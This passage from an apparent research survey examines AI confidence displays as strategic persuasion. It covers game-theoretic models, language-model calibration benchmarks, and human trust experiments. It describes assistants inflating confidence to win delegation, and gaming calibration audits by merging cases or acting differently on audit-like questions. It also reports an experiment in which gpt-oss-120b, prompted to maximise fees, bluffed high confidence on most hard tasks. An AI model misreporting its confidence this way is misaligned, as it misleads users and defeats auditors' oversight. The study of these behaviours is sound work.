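Without commitment the rule would not hold, because the assistant would rather display "high" on the remaining third of hard tasks too. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that no other form of communication gives the sender a higher expected payoff than commitment does. A fee-seeking assistant therefore can't get a user who reasons correctly to delegate more than 5/6 of her tasks, whether its displays are free, penalised or checkable, unless it also pays her.

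Sometimes the company's best rule is to reveal nothing. If only one task in ten were hard, the user would delegate every task even without a display, so adding a display could only reduce the company's fees.

### Calibrated, but no help to the user

Suppose the company now replaces "high" with "70%" and "low" with "40%". Both figures are accurate. Six in ten of the tasks marked "70%" are easy, so the assistant gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7 of them right. But 70% is also the user's reliance threshold, so delegating such a task is worth 6 to her, the same as doing it herself. She therefore delegates 5/6 of her work but gains nothing from having the assistant, even though it is perfectly calibrated. The labels do discriminate slightly between right and wrong answers, with mean confidence about 0.05 higher on right ones, compared with 0.27 under the honest display, but this doesn't improve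 her decisions enough to benefit her.

Checking the assistant's record wouldn't reveal the problem. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert whose client follows her forecasts only while they pass a calibration test on past results. She can merge cases and still pass, but she can't claim more certainty than she has. In one example, the chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. Over ten days, those forecasts pass the test, and so do vaguer forecasts of 60% and 40%, but forecasts of 100% and 0% fail.

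Jain and Perchet proved that if the penalty for failing the test is large enough, an expert who knows the true probabilities can get the same long-run payoff as she would with commitment. They apply this to a financial platform that gains reputation from precise forecasts but gets more use from vague ones, because users then spend longer looking for information. The true chance that the market is in a good state is always either 5% or 95%. For some values of the two benefits, the platform does best by displaying 15% and 85%, mixing the cases so that one in nine under each label is of the opposite kind.

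Calibration still protects the user from some losses. Jain and Perchet show that a receiver who takes calibrated forecasts at face value does at least as well in the long run as she would by always taking the same action. In the delegation example, always working alone gives her 6, and so does following the "70%" label. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) gives a related guarantee for a single predictor that serves many users with different aims. Neither guarantee ensures that the user gets any of the gain that more informative forecasts would bring.

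The protection also depends on how strictly someone enforces calibration. A finite record always contains some error, so a practical test has to allow a margin. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) examines how a designer would use that margin if users took the predictions at face value. When the designer's payoff depends only on the prediction, the designer's best predictor is overconfident at the top of the scale, underconfident at the bottom and accurate in between.

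In the delegation example, the company would use all of the allowed expected calibration error, ε, to label more hard tasks "70%". It can give that label to a share (0.25 + ε)/0.3 of all tasks, up to a maximum of 1.

| Rule | Tasks delegated | Success rate on delegated tasks | User's average payoff | Assistant's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest display | 50% | 90% | 7 | 0.5 |
| Most delegation, perfect calibration | 83% | 70% | 6 | 0.83 |
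| Most delegation, error of 2 points allowed | 90% | 68% | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| Most delegation, error of 5 points allowed | 100% | 65% | 5.5 | 1 |

Here, an error of 5 percentage points is enough for the display to show "70%" on everything. A user who trusted it would then do worse than with no assistant.

An auditor who can tell different kinds of task apart could detect the merging by checking each label's accuracy separately for each kind. If answers marked "70%" are right 90% of the time on one recognisable kind and 40% on another, the assistant could have given users more information.

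### A designer who serves the user

A designer who wanted only to help the user would choose the honest display, because information can never make her decisions worse on average. A company that also cares about its own income may still choose it. Marking a hard task "high" earns the company a fee of 1 and lowers the user's payoff by 3, so honesty is its best rule if it values each unit of her payoff at more than a third of a unit of its own income. Below a third, it chooses the same rule as a company that cares only about fees, and the user is no better off.

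Users can also benefit because they differ. Suppose half of all users have a reliance threshold of 0.7, and the other half, who need less effort to do the work themselves, have one of 0.8. The company can't tell the two groups apart, so it must use one rule for everyone. Only the first group would delegate on a "70%" label, so the company does better to mark a quarter of hard tasks "high", which makes the label right 80% of the time. Everyone then delegates 62.5% of their tasks. The users with the higher threshold still gain nothing, but the others average 6.63 instead of 6.

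A large customer could also announce its own standard. If it refused to delegate unless "high" answers were right 90% of the time, a company that wanted its business would have to mark only easy tasks "high", and the customer would average 7. The customer would lose nothing by refusing a 70% label but would lose 1 per task by refusing an 80% label, so the company might offer 80% and expect the customer to back down.

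### How much a misaligned adviser can reveal

The user gains nothing in the delegation example, which involves only one yes-or-no question, whether the task is easy. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) asked how much a person could gain when an AI with different aims advises her on many such questions at once. In their model, the person guesses whether each of n facts is true or false and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI has the correct answers, and its goal is to have her guess "true" as often as possible. It commits to a rule for its messages, and she knows the rule and the prior probability of every combination of answers.

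Let R₀ be her expected score without any message, and let R be the highest expected score she can get under a rule that is optimal for the AI. Yachbes and Tardos proved that

R ≤ (n + R₀) / 2.

The AI's advice can therefore eliminate at most half the errors she would make alone. She can always expect to get at least half the facts right by guessing the more likely answer to each, so R is at most 3/2 of R₀.

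The proof has two steps. First, her score and the AI's can't both be high. On each fact, the two scores add up to at most 2 if it is true and 1 if it is false, because when a fact is false, either she gets a point for guessing "false" or the AI gets one for getting her to guess "true". Second, the AI can always use a fairly good rule, which is to draw a second combination of facts at random from the prior and show her both without indicating which is real. She is then willing to guess "true" for any fact that is true in either combination. The AI's best rule must give it at least as many points as this one, which limits her score.

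If the facts are independent, she gains nothing from the AI's advice. The AI can treat each fact as the prosecutor treats each defendant, mixing in just enough false ones to make her willing to guess "true". If the facts are weakly dependent, so that every combination is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be under independence, she gains at most ηn points. With 100 facts and η at 0.02, for example, the advice could add no more than 2 correct answers.

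Stronger dependence helps her because a message about one fact also reveals something about others. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six facts in which her expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of about 1.26. One message leaves her with two possible combinations, which differ only in the last two facts. She is certain of the other four and guesses "true" for both of the last two, so she gets five right. The AI averages five "true" guesses, the most any rule could give it.

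The largest possible ratio is therefore between 1.26 and 1.5. This limits her gain but doesn't guarantee that she gains anything. Yachbes and Tardos also assume that the AI knows every fact, and they leave open what happens when it knows only some of them or when several AIs compete. For confidence displays, their results suggest that a fee-seeking designer would reveal most when tasks are closely related, because a label on one task would then give information about the rest.

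### Can a company bind itself?

These results depend on the receiver knowing the rule and the sender sticking to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that these conditions are realistic in several settings. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused. Schools set grading policies before they see students' work. Medical researchers who want to publish in a major journal must register the design of a clinical trial before enrolling patients.

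A deployed AI system has some of the same features. One model and one interface serve many users, so the company sets a general rule instead of deciding case by case whether to bluff. An auditor can submit thousands of tasks with known answers and record the labels. Instructions written in advance can also serve as the rule. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models play both sender and receiver in situations such as writing recommendation letters, and treated choosing a strategy as choosing a prompt. Their method reproduced the standard theoretical results, but they built the commitment assumption into the game, so this doesn't show that real users would know the prompt.

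In practice, users usually don't know the display rule. Feng and Tang note that companies often keep the workings of their models secret. An update can change how a model displays confidence, so an audit of last month's version may not apply to today's. The rule can also depend on context. The same answer may get a different label if the question is worded differently, and a system could be more careful with questions that look like part of an audit.

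A rule is particularly hard to believe when following it would clearly hurt the sender. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) considers only rules that never require the sender to send a message that leaves it worse off than revealing nothing. The delegation-maximising rule meets this condition because, although it requires "low" on a third of hard tasks, the user wouldn't have delegated those tasks without a display either. If most tasks were easy and she delegated by default, each honest "low" would cost the company a fee, and she would have more reason to doubt that the company was following the rule.

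### When users can't verify the rule

If users can verify nothing, announcing a rule is cheap talk, and the user again does all the work herself. The company loses the 0.83 per task it would get under the delegation-maximising rule, while the user loses nothing relative to that rule and 1 relative to an honest one. A company that plans to use the delegation-maximising rule therefore has more to gain from proving its rule than its users do.

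Partial evidence can be enough to make a rule credible. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) assume that receivers see only how often the sender uses each message, as when a university publishes its grade distribution. The sender can then cheat undetected only by swapping messages between cases. If its payoff doesn't depend on the hidden state, swapping gains it nothing, so Lin and Liu count every rule as credible. The flat-fee assistant is in this position once the company publishes that 5/6 of its answers are labelled "high". However, the assistant would earn just as much by assigning the labels at random, so the user has to trust it to follow a rule it has no incentive to follow.

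Sometimes the sender does gain from swapping. In Lin and Liu's example, a used-car dealer wants to sell every car but loses less by keeping a good one. He could promise to pass all the good cars and some bad ones, then fail the good cars and pass the same number of bad ones in their place. Buyers expect this, so he sells nothing. An assistant that charged more for hard tasks, because they take longer, would have a similar reason to swap its labels.

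A small fine can keep the display honest if the number of "high" labels is also fixed. Suppose the company publishes that it marks exactly half of all tasks "high", and it pays 0.1 whenever one of them fails. On its own, the fine would have to be at least 1.67 to prevent bluffing. But when the number of labels is fixed, the assistant can choose only where to put them, and total fines are lowest when it puts them on the easy tasks. The display is then fully honest, provided that users can check the frequency and half the tasks really are easy.

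Users may also suspect that the company follows its announced rule only some of the time. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) analyses a sender whose announced rule produces the message with probability χ. Otherwise the sender chooses the message after seeing the state, and the receiver can't tell which happened. In the delegation example, the company would display "high" whenever it chose the message. The user delegates only if "high" appears on at most two thirds of hard tasks, so χ must be at least 1/3. She needed the same share of honest assistants in the last round of the Confidence Game.

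When credibility is above 1/3, the company can offset its interference by announcing a stricter rule and still be delegated 5/6 of the tasks. At 1/3, the announced rule must be completely honest. Just below 1/3, delegation drops to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues show that such sudden collapses are common in their model, though they rarely happen when the sender starts with full credibility.

The user averages 6 for every value of χ, but mistrust can help a receiver who has more than two options. In one of their examples, a government wants a firm to invest and has its central bank report on the economy. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm can make a large investment, a small one or none. If the bank always follows the announced rule, the government chooses a vague report, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank follows the rule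 only two thirds of the time, the government has to announce a fully revealing report to be believed, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. A user who could check an answer, as well as accept or reject it, might benefit from mistrust in the same way.

The company may also be able to prove individual results while hiding how many tests it ran. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, found that a sender in this position can still do as well as with full commitment if two conditions hold. The sender must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must have some response that the sender likes no better than any response it would get under the commitment rule. In the delegation example, that response is refusing to delegate.

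Suppose easy tasks always pass a test the assistant can run, and the assistant shows the user any pass it gets. If she knows that it runs the test only once, the company's best test is one that hard tasks pass two thirds of the time. Now suppose that after each run there is a 50% chance that the assistant can run the test again, and the user doesn't know how many times it did. The test then has to be stricter to have the same effect, because she discounts a pass to allow for hidden failures. Hard tasks should now pass half the time on each run. If she knew this stricter test had run only once, a pass would imply a 73% chance of success, but allowing for hidden failures lowers her estimate to 70%.

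This equilibrium isn't guaranteed. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) studies a related model in which the sender can run additional experiments, and identifies conditions under which the sender always gets a lower payoff than it would with commitment.

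## What language models' confidence displays reveal

A fine or a fixed display rule can lead an assistant to reveal its estimate of its chance of success, but neither helps if the assistant can't tell easy tasks from hard ones. Researchers test whether a model can do this by giving it questions with known answers, asking for its confidence in each answer, and checking whether that confidence is higher when the answer is right. Most of these tests give the model no incentive to exaggerate.

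### Measuring discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. For every confidence cut-off, the curve plots the share of right answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the figures separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has a higher figure than every wrong one.

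Suppose a model gives three right answers, with confidence figures of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones, with 80% and 50%. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right answer has the higher figure in four pairs, the wrong answer in one, and the two tie in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. Halving all five figures would worsen the model's calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on how the figures are ranked.

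Even an honest assistant that knows its exact chances of success won't usually reach an AUROC of 1, because it will fail at some easy tasks and succeed at some hard ones. In the delegation example, the AUROC is 0.77 for the honest display and 0.59 for the display rule that maximises delegation. That rule leaves the user no better off than without an assistant, so a display with an AUROC slightly above 0.5 may not help her.

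### Stated confidence when nothing is at stake

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets app developers use on customers' devices. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% and had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly below the chance level of 0.5. About 68% of its answers were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of at least 80%. The display was almost pooling, although nothing in the test rewarded bluffing.

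Other visible features of the model's confident answers did little to help users spot errors either. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 of these features, such as length and hedging, and it reached an AUROC of only about 0.55. Asking the same question five times and comparing the answers worked better, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on mathematical word problems. For three other small models, stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52.

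Many larger models do better. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models in March and April 2026 on up to 1,500 questions each from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.806 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.800 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.765 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.649 |
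| Gemma 3 27B | 0.565 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.498 |

The result for gpt-oss-120b covers only 518 questions, because the software could not find a confidence value in most of its other responses. Across all the models, stated confidence was best at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers in applied and professional subjects, with an average AUROC of 0.75, and worst in formal reasoning and natural science, with about 0.66.

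A newer model can have a higher AUROC because it is less confident in its errors, or because it no longer makes the errors that the older model was most confident about. Claude Opus 4.5 had a higher AUROC than Opus 4.1, and on confident errors that both models made, its average confidence was 81%, compared with 89% for Opus 4.1. The AUROC also rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, but mainly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had confidently got wrong. On the few questions that only the newer model got wrong, its confidence still averaged 91%.

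In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models how confident they were in their answers to 99 trivia questions. This stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures are imprecise because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight. Comparing repeated answers worked less well, with AUROCs of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. For four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Sonnet's, all three additional attempts gave the same wrong answer.

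*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and scored them with the Brier score, which is 1 minus a model's average quadratic score, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best, at 0.103, while a person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367, even though it was one of Google's newest models in the test, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee a useful confidence display.

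### When the task is at the edge of a model's ability

On much harder tasks, even a very capable model's confidence estimates can rank problems usefully and still be far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. They excluded problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's estimates for these averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

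The AUROC was 0.714, a rough estimate because there were only nine successes. The model solved four of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance of solving, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use its confidence figures to decide which problems to have it try first. But if she took them literally and relied on the model whenever it stated at least 70%, she would get six solutions from 26 problems.

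Some of the overconfidence probably comes from how the model chose the problems, because selecting problems with high estimates tends to pick out overestimates. The experiment also can't show how the model would use the lower half of the scale.

### The wording and timing of the question

A model's stated confidence also depends on how and when someone asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and used different but equivalent ways to ask how likely it was to be right. In one version, they asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from 100%. The stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. If a user relied only on answers with at least 80% confidence, the change of wording would alter her decision on 4% to 9% of answers.

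*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that redesigned prompts reduced calibration error and spread the confidence figures more widely when GPT, Claude and Gemini models judged texts. Timing can matter even more. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematical problems had an AUROC of 0.50 when the model stated it before solving the problem and 0.79 when stated afterwards. A user who has learned what "80%" means under one prompt therefore can't assume it means the same under another.

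### Internal confidence and stated confidence

A model's stated confidence may leave out some of the information the model has about its chance of being right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compares two measures of confidence in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. The first is the probability the model gave its chosen option in a multiple-choice question, which the researchers adjusted to improve calibration. For the second, they showed the model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale.

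The models then received the same 1,000 questions again, this time with the option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, mostly those where its output probabilities had shown low confidence the first time. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Its confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did.

To test whether confidence caused Gemma to abstain, Kumaran and colleagues altered the model's activations, the numbers its layers pass on as it processes a question. They first averaged the activations for 25 questions with high confidence and for 25 with low confidence, and took the difference. Adding a scaled copy of this difference to the activations on new questions made the model more confident, and subtracting it made the model less confident. Gemma normally abstained 28% of the time. The strongest shift towards low confidence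 raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest shift towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. About two thirds of the effect came through changes in the model's confidence, and about a quarter through a change in how readily it abstained at a given level of confidence.

In all four models, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than output probabilities did, and the two measures were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence still helped to predict whether a model would abstain after the researchers controlled for output probabilities, so it reflects something that influences the model's behaviour.

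The models also abstained more often when the researchers raised the confidence level below which they were told to abstain. By contrast, announcing a larger penalty for errors had almost no effect in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. An explicit cut-off may be easier to follow because the model doesn't have to work it out from the payoffs. Even so, Gemma hardly responded until the researchers reworded the instruction.

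Stated confidence leaves out more information in some models than in others. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small model, on trivia questions. The model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554. The AUROC was 0.701 for a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first words, and 0.837 for a simple classifier trained on its internal activations. But in the larger Gemma model that Kumaran and colleagues studied, a similar analysis of activations just before the answer reached only 0.59 on a different set of questions, so better access to that model's internals would not have told users much more about which answers were right.

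Training can make a model's stated confidence reflect some of the hidden information. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 questions ten times, then trained it to state a confidence that matched how often it had answered that question correctly. The AUROC rose to 0.774 on new questions. An earlier attempt had failed because it left out questions that the model usually got wrong, so the training data contained almost no examples of low confidence. But even in the successful version, the model stated either 5% or 95% almost every time, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 57% to 50%.

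A company's instructions can also lead a model to state something it knows to be false. Anthropic reports that when its model Mythos 5.1 judges the harm to be low, it is more willing than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt (the deploying company's standing instructions) that asks it to do so.

### A language model in the Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, the role of the strategic assistant in the first of the Confidence Game's two rounds. They told the model its true chance of success so that they could study incentives separately from errors of self-assessment. Easy tasks had an 85% chance of success and hard ones 15%. An able assistant would face easy tasks 80% of the time and a less able one 20% of the time. A completed task was worth 1 to the user, the effort of doing it herself reduced her payoff by 0.5, and the assistant's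 fee was 0.1. Her reliance threshold was therefore 1 − (0.5 − 0.1)/1 = 0.6.

The researchers created 100 situations by combining five levels of the user's initial belief in the assistant's honesty, five levels of belief in its ability (both ranging from 10% to 90%), and four values of δ, the weight on the first round's fee. In each situation, they presented an easy task 20 times and a hard task 20 times. Of the 4,000 responses, 3,999 were usable. They told the model in the prompt that it was able and strategic and should maximise its weighted fees. Before choosing a display, it had to write down the payoff it expected from each one in this round and the next.

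The model displayed "high" on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. It bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks in 75 of the 100 situations. The prompt gave the true probability, so these bluffs can't be mistakes about its ability. But the prompt also instructed it to pursue fees and explained that a strategic agent's signal need not match the truth. The 56% measures how often the model bluffs when its instructions favour bluffing, and is weak evidence of how often it would bluff without such instructions.

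This much bluffing can make a display of high confidence useless. If half of all tasks were easy and every assistant behaved like this one, a task marked "high" would have a 59.6% chance of success. That is just below the user's threshold, so she would do every task herself.

### How its choices differed from equilibrium

In the robust region, where the user's trust survives a failure, a strategic assistant should bluff on every hard task however patient it is. In the fragile region, where one failure can end her trust, it should do so only if δ is above about 0.46. The table compares these predictions with the model's average bluffing rates.

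| Region | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Robust, equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fragile, model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Fragile, equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

The model bluffed more when δ rose from 0.45 to 0.65, as the theory predicts for the fragile region. But it also bluffed more in the robust region, where it had no reputation to lose. The close match in the fragile region at low values of δ is partly a coincidence, because it compares averages. Equilibrium bluffing rates there range from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rate hardly changed with those beliefs.

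The payoffs the model wrote down help explain the difference. When it gave the two displays different total payoffs, it chose the one with the higher total 95% of the time, so its choices were consistent with its forecasts, but the forecasts were wrong. When the user was certain to delegate after "high", the model's forecast probability of delegation averaged 68%. On hard tasks in the robust region, where the next fee was guaranteed, it forecast only 44% of that fee whichever display it chose.

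When Arghal and colleagues put the model's own forecasts for the next round into the theory's decision rule, the rule predicted a jump of 17 percentage points in the robust region, compared with the 16 they had measured. So the model seems to have bluffed less than it profitably could because it underestimated how much the user trusted it. However, it wrote the forecasts in the same response as its choice, so they may partly be a justification of that choice.

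Bluffing also depended on the prompt. Across five versions of the prompt, the bluffing rate on hard tasks ranged from 56% to 86%, and the main results come from the version with the lowest rate. The rate was 83% in a version that asked only for the display, without the written payoffs or the explicit reminder about the next round. Low displays on easy tasks were too rare to test the theory's predictions about under-reporting.

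### Real questions, with and without the game

In a second experiment, the same model had to estimate its own chance of success, and it could now state any confidence from 0 to 1. Arghal and colleagues used 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the SuperGPQA test. They asked each question both plainly and as part of the game, repeating some several times, for a total of 1,088 comparisons.

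| Measure | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Mean confidence on right answers minus mean on wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was at least 0.9 | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 0.096 to 0.192. Nearly two thirds of that increase came from a drop in accuracy that the researchers couldn't explain. Accuracy also fell when they shortened the game prompt, removed its limit on response length, or removed its instruction to reason about the user.

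The loss of discrimination is clearer evidence that the display became less useful. In the game, the model stated at least 60% confidence 65% of the time on questions where it had stated less than 60% when asked plainly. More than half of its figures in the game were exactly 100%. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, the average stated confidence was nearly the same in both conditions, but 26% of the answers were wrong in the game, compared with 13% outside it.

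### What the user loses

Arghal and colleagues estimated how much the bluffing in the first experiment would reduce a user's payoff. No person took part, so they calculated the user's choices from the model of the game. They compared her payoff in four cases: with no assistant, with a fully honest one, with the measured bluffing if she believes every display, and with the same bluffing if she knows how often the assistant bluffs and responds as well as she can. The gain from delegation is the difference between her payoffs with an honest assistant and with none.

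In the original delegation example, the user averages 6 without an assistant and 7 with an honest one, so the gain from delegation is 1. If the assistant always displays "high" and she believes it, she averages 5.5, which is a loss of 1.5 compared with an honest assistant, or 150% of the gain. If she understands that the display is uninformative, she averages 6. This avoids 0.5 of the loss, but the other 1 remains because she can no longer use the display to identify easy tasks.

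At the measured bluffing rates, a user who believed every display would lose an average of 68% of the gain from delegation. About 71% of that loss, or 48% of the gain, comes from missing information, so she could not recover it however well she understood the assistant's habits. She could avoid the rest by responding correctly to the bluffing. The unrecoverable share of the loss is 59% when one assistant in ten is honest and 95% when nine in ten are.

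These estimates include a second round that the researchers did not test. They assumed that strategic assistants would bluff on every hard task in that round, as the theory predicts, and the round accounts for about two thirds of the 68% loss. They also assumed that less able assistants bluff as often as able ones. When they checked this in 20 situations with a different version of the prompt, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often after being told it was less able, so this assumption makes the estimates somewhat too high. However, the most harmful version of the prompt would have raised the loss to 85%.

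Greater ability reduces a trusting user's loss but doesn't eliminate it. If every assistant were strategic, she would lose 562% of the gain from delegation when all assistants were less able, and 36% when all were able. The first figure is so high partly because few tasks are easy for less able assistants, so she would gain little even from honest displays. She would be better off without an assistant unless at least 64% of these assistants were able.

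Knowing how often assistants bluff can even hurt a user who misjudges the assistants' ability. If more than about 73% of these strategic assistants were able, a user who knew the bluffing rates but kept the experiment's range of beliefs about honesty and ability would do worse on average than the trusting user. The informed user would too often refuse to delegate to assistants that were likely to succeed.

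## How people respond to AI confidence displays

Arghal and colleagues estimated the cost of bluffing using a simulated user who applies Bayes' rule exactly. A real person has to work out what a label means, correct for any bias in it, and then act on it even when it conflicts with her own judgement. In experiments, people make mistakes at each step, trusting a display too much in some settings and giving it too little weight in others.

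### Labels taken at face value

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles. On eight of the 20, the label matched the AI's accuracy, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven, the AI showed high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. On the other five, it showed medium confidence.

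Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers when the AI's confidence label matched whether its answer was correct, and by only 2 points when it didn't. People whose first answer was wrong usually accepted correct advice if it was labelled high-confidence, and usually rejected it if it was labelled low-confidence. A high-confidence label on wrong advice also led more people to abandon a correct first answer, although most still kept it.

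Fregosi and colleagues call the first group of puzzles calibrated and the second miscalibrated, but calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, and every participant saw both groups mixed together. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, eight had a high label on a right answer or a low label on a wrong one, and seven had the reverse. Someone who knew that record would have paid little attention to the labels. The participants didn't know it, so they took the labels literally, as the trusting user in the delegation example does with "high".

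A record of past accuracy can help people decide when to trust an AI. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to predict whether individuals in an American census survey earned more than $80,000. One group had no help. The others saw predictions from a program that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the predictions, while others also saw either the program's overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy on similar individuals. Everyone made 40 predictions and learned after each one whether it was right.

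Any information about the program's performance improved people's results. The confidence figures and the accuracy on similar individuals both helped people judge when to follow the program, even though the researchers had made both figures misleadingly high for half of the program's errors. Accuracy on similar individuals seemed to help slightly more. It has another advantage if the sender has an incentive to exaggerate, because an outsider with the same records can recalculate it.

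### Learning to correct a display

In theory, a user who knows that an assistant says "90%" when it means 70% loses nothing. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn such corrections from experience. Each of their 200 participants watched 50 short animations of coloured dots. After each animation, an AI stated which colour had more dots and how confident it was, and the participant judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. Participants found out immediately whether their judgement was correct and earned a cent if it was.

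The AI was right half the time, but the meaning of its confidence figures differed between four groups. The table shows the median figure for right and wrong answers, and how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| Display | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
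| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People corrected almost completely for overconfident and underconfident displays. With the overconfident display, they accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first, but this fell to 19% by the end. Their final accuracy was about the same as with the standard display, though below the 97% that a perfect learner could reach.

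Li and Steyvers explain this with a model in which each person translates the displayed confidence c into a perceived chance v that the AI is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

The logarithms turn probabilities into log odds, which are zero at 50% and have no upper or lower limit. The number b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers v at every level of confidence. The number w is sensitivity to the display. If w is zero, the person ignores the figure, and if it is negative, v falls as the displayed confidence rises. A person with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the display literally.

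After each trial, she compares what happened with what she expected. Let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Her error is g − v, and she adjusts both numbers in proportion to it:

b increases by α × (g − v)

w increases by α′ × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c)).

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to describe how animals learn from rewards. The learning rates α and α′ can differ from each other, and each can depend on whether the AI was right or wrong on that trial.

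On average, participants began with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, so they took "50%" to mean a 65% chance and "70%" to mean 77%. In the overconfident group, the average learning rates for errors were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. If the AI then displays 70% and is wrong, b falls to 0.25 and w to 0.66 at those rates, and the participant now takes "70%" to mean 69% and "50%" to mean 56%. By the last trial, b in this group had fallen to about −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8. A participant with those values takes "50%" to mean 13% and "90%" to mean almost 99%. Overall, the model's predictions matched 75% of participants' choices.

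The reversed display was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted anyone whose accuracy was 60% or less in the last 20 trials as a non-learner. With the reversed display, 44% of participants were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% with each of the other displays. The learners ended with a strongly negative w, averaging −2.15. The non-learners ended with a w of almost exactly zero, which means they had stopped believing the display but had not discovered that they could use it in reverse. Both groups started with the same expectation that higher confidence meant greater accuracy, but the learners revised their sensitivity about 30 times as fast after the AI's errors.

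One equilibrium of the Confidence Game is less plausible with human users. When honest assistants are a minority, strategic ones can display "low" on easy tasks and "high" on hard ones, as long as users delegate after "low". But many people in Li and Steyvers's experiment failed to learn this kind of reversed reading in 50 trials, even with feedback after each one. An assistant that displayed "low" to attract work would probably lose it.

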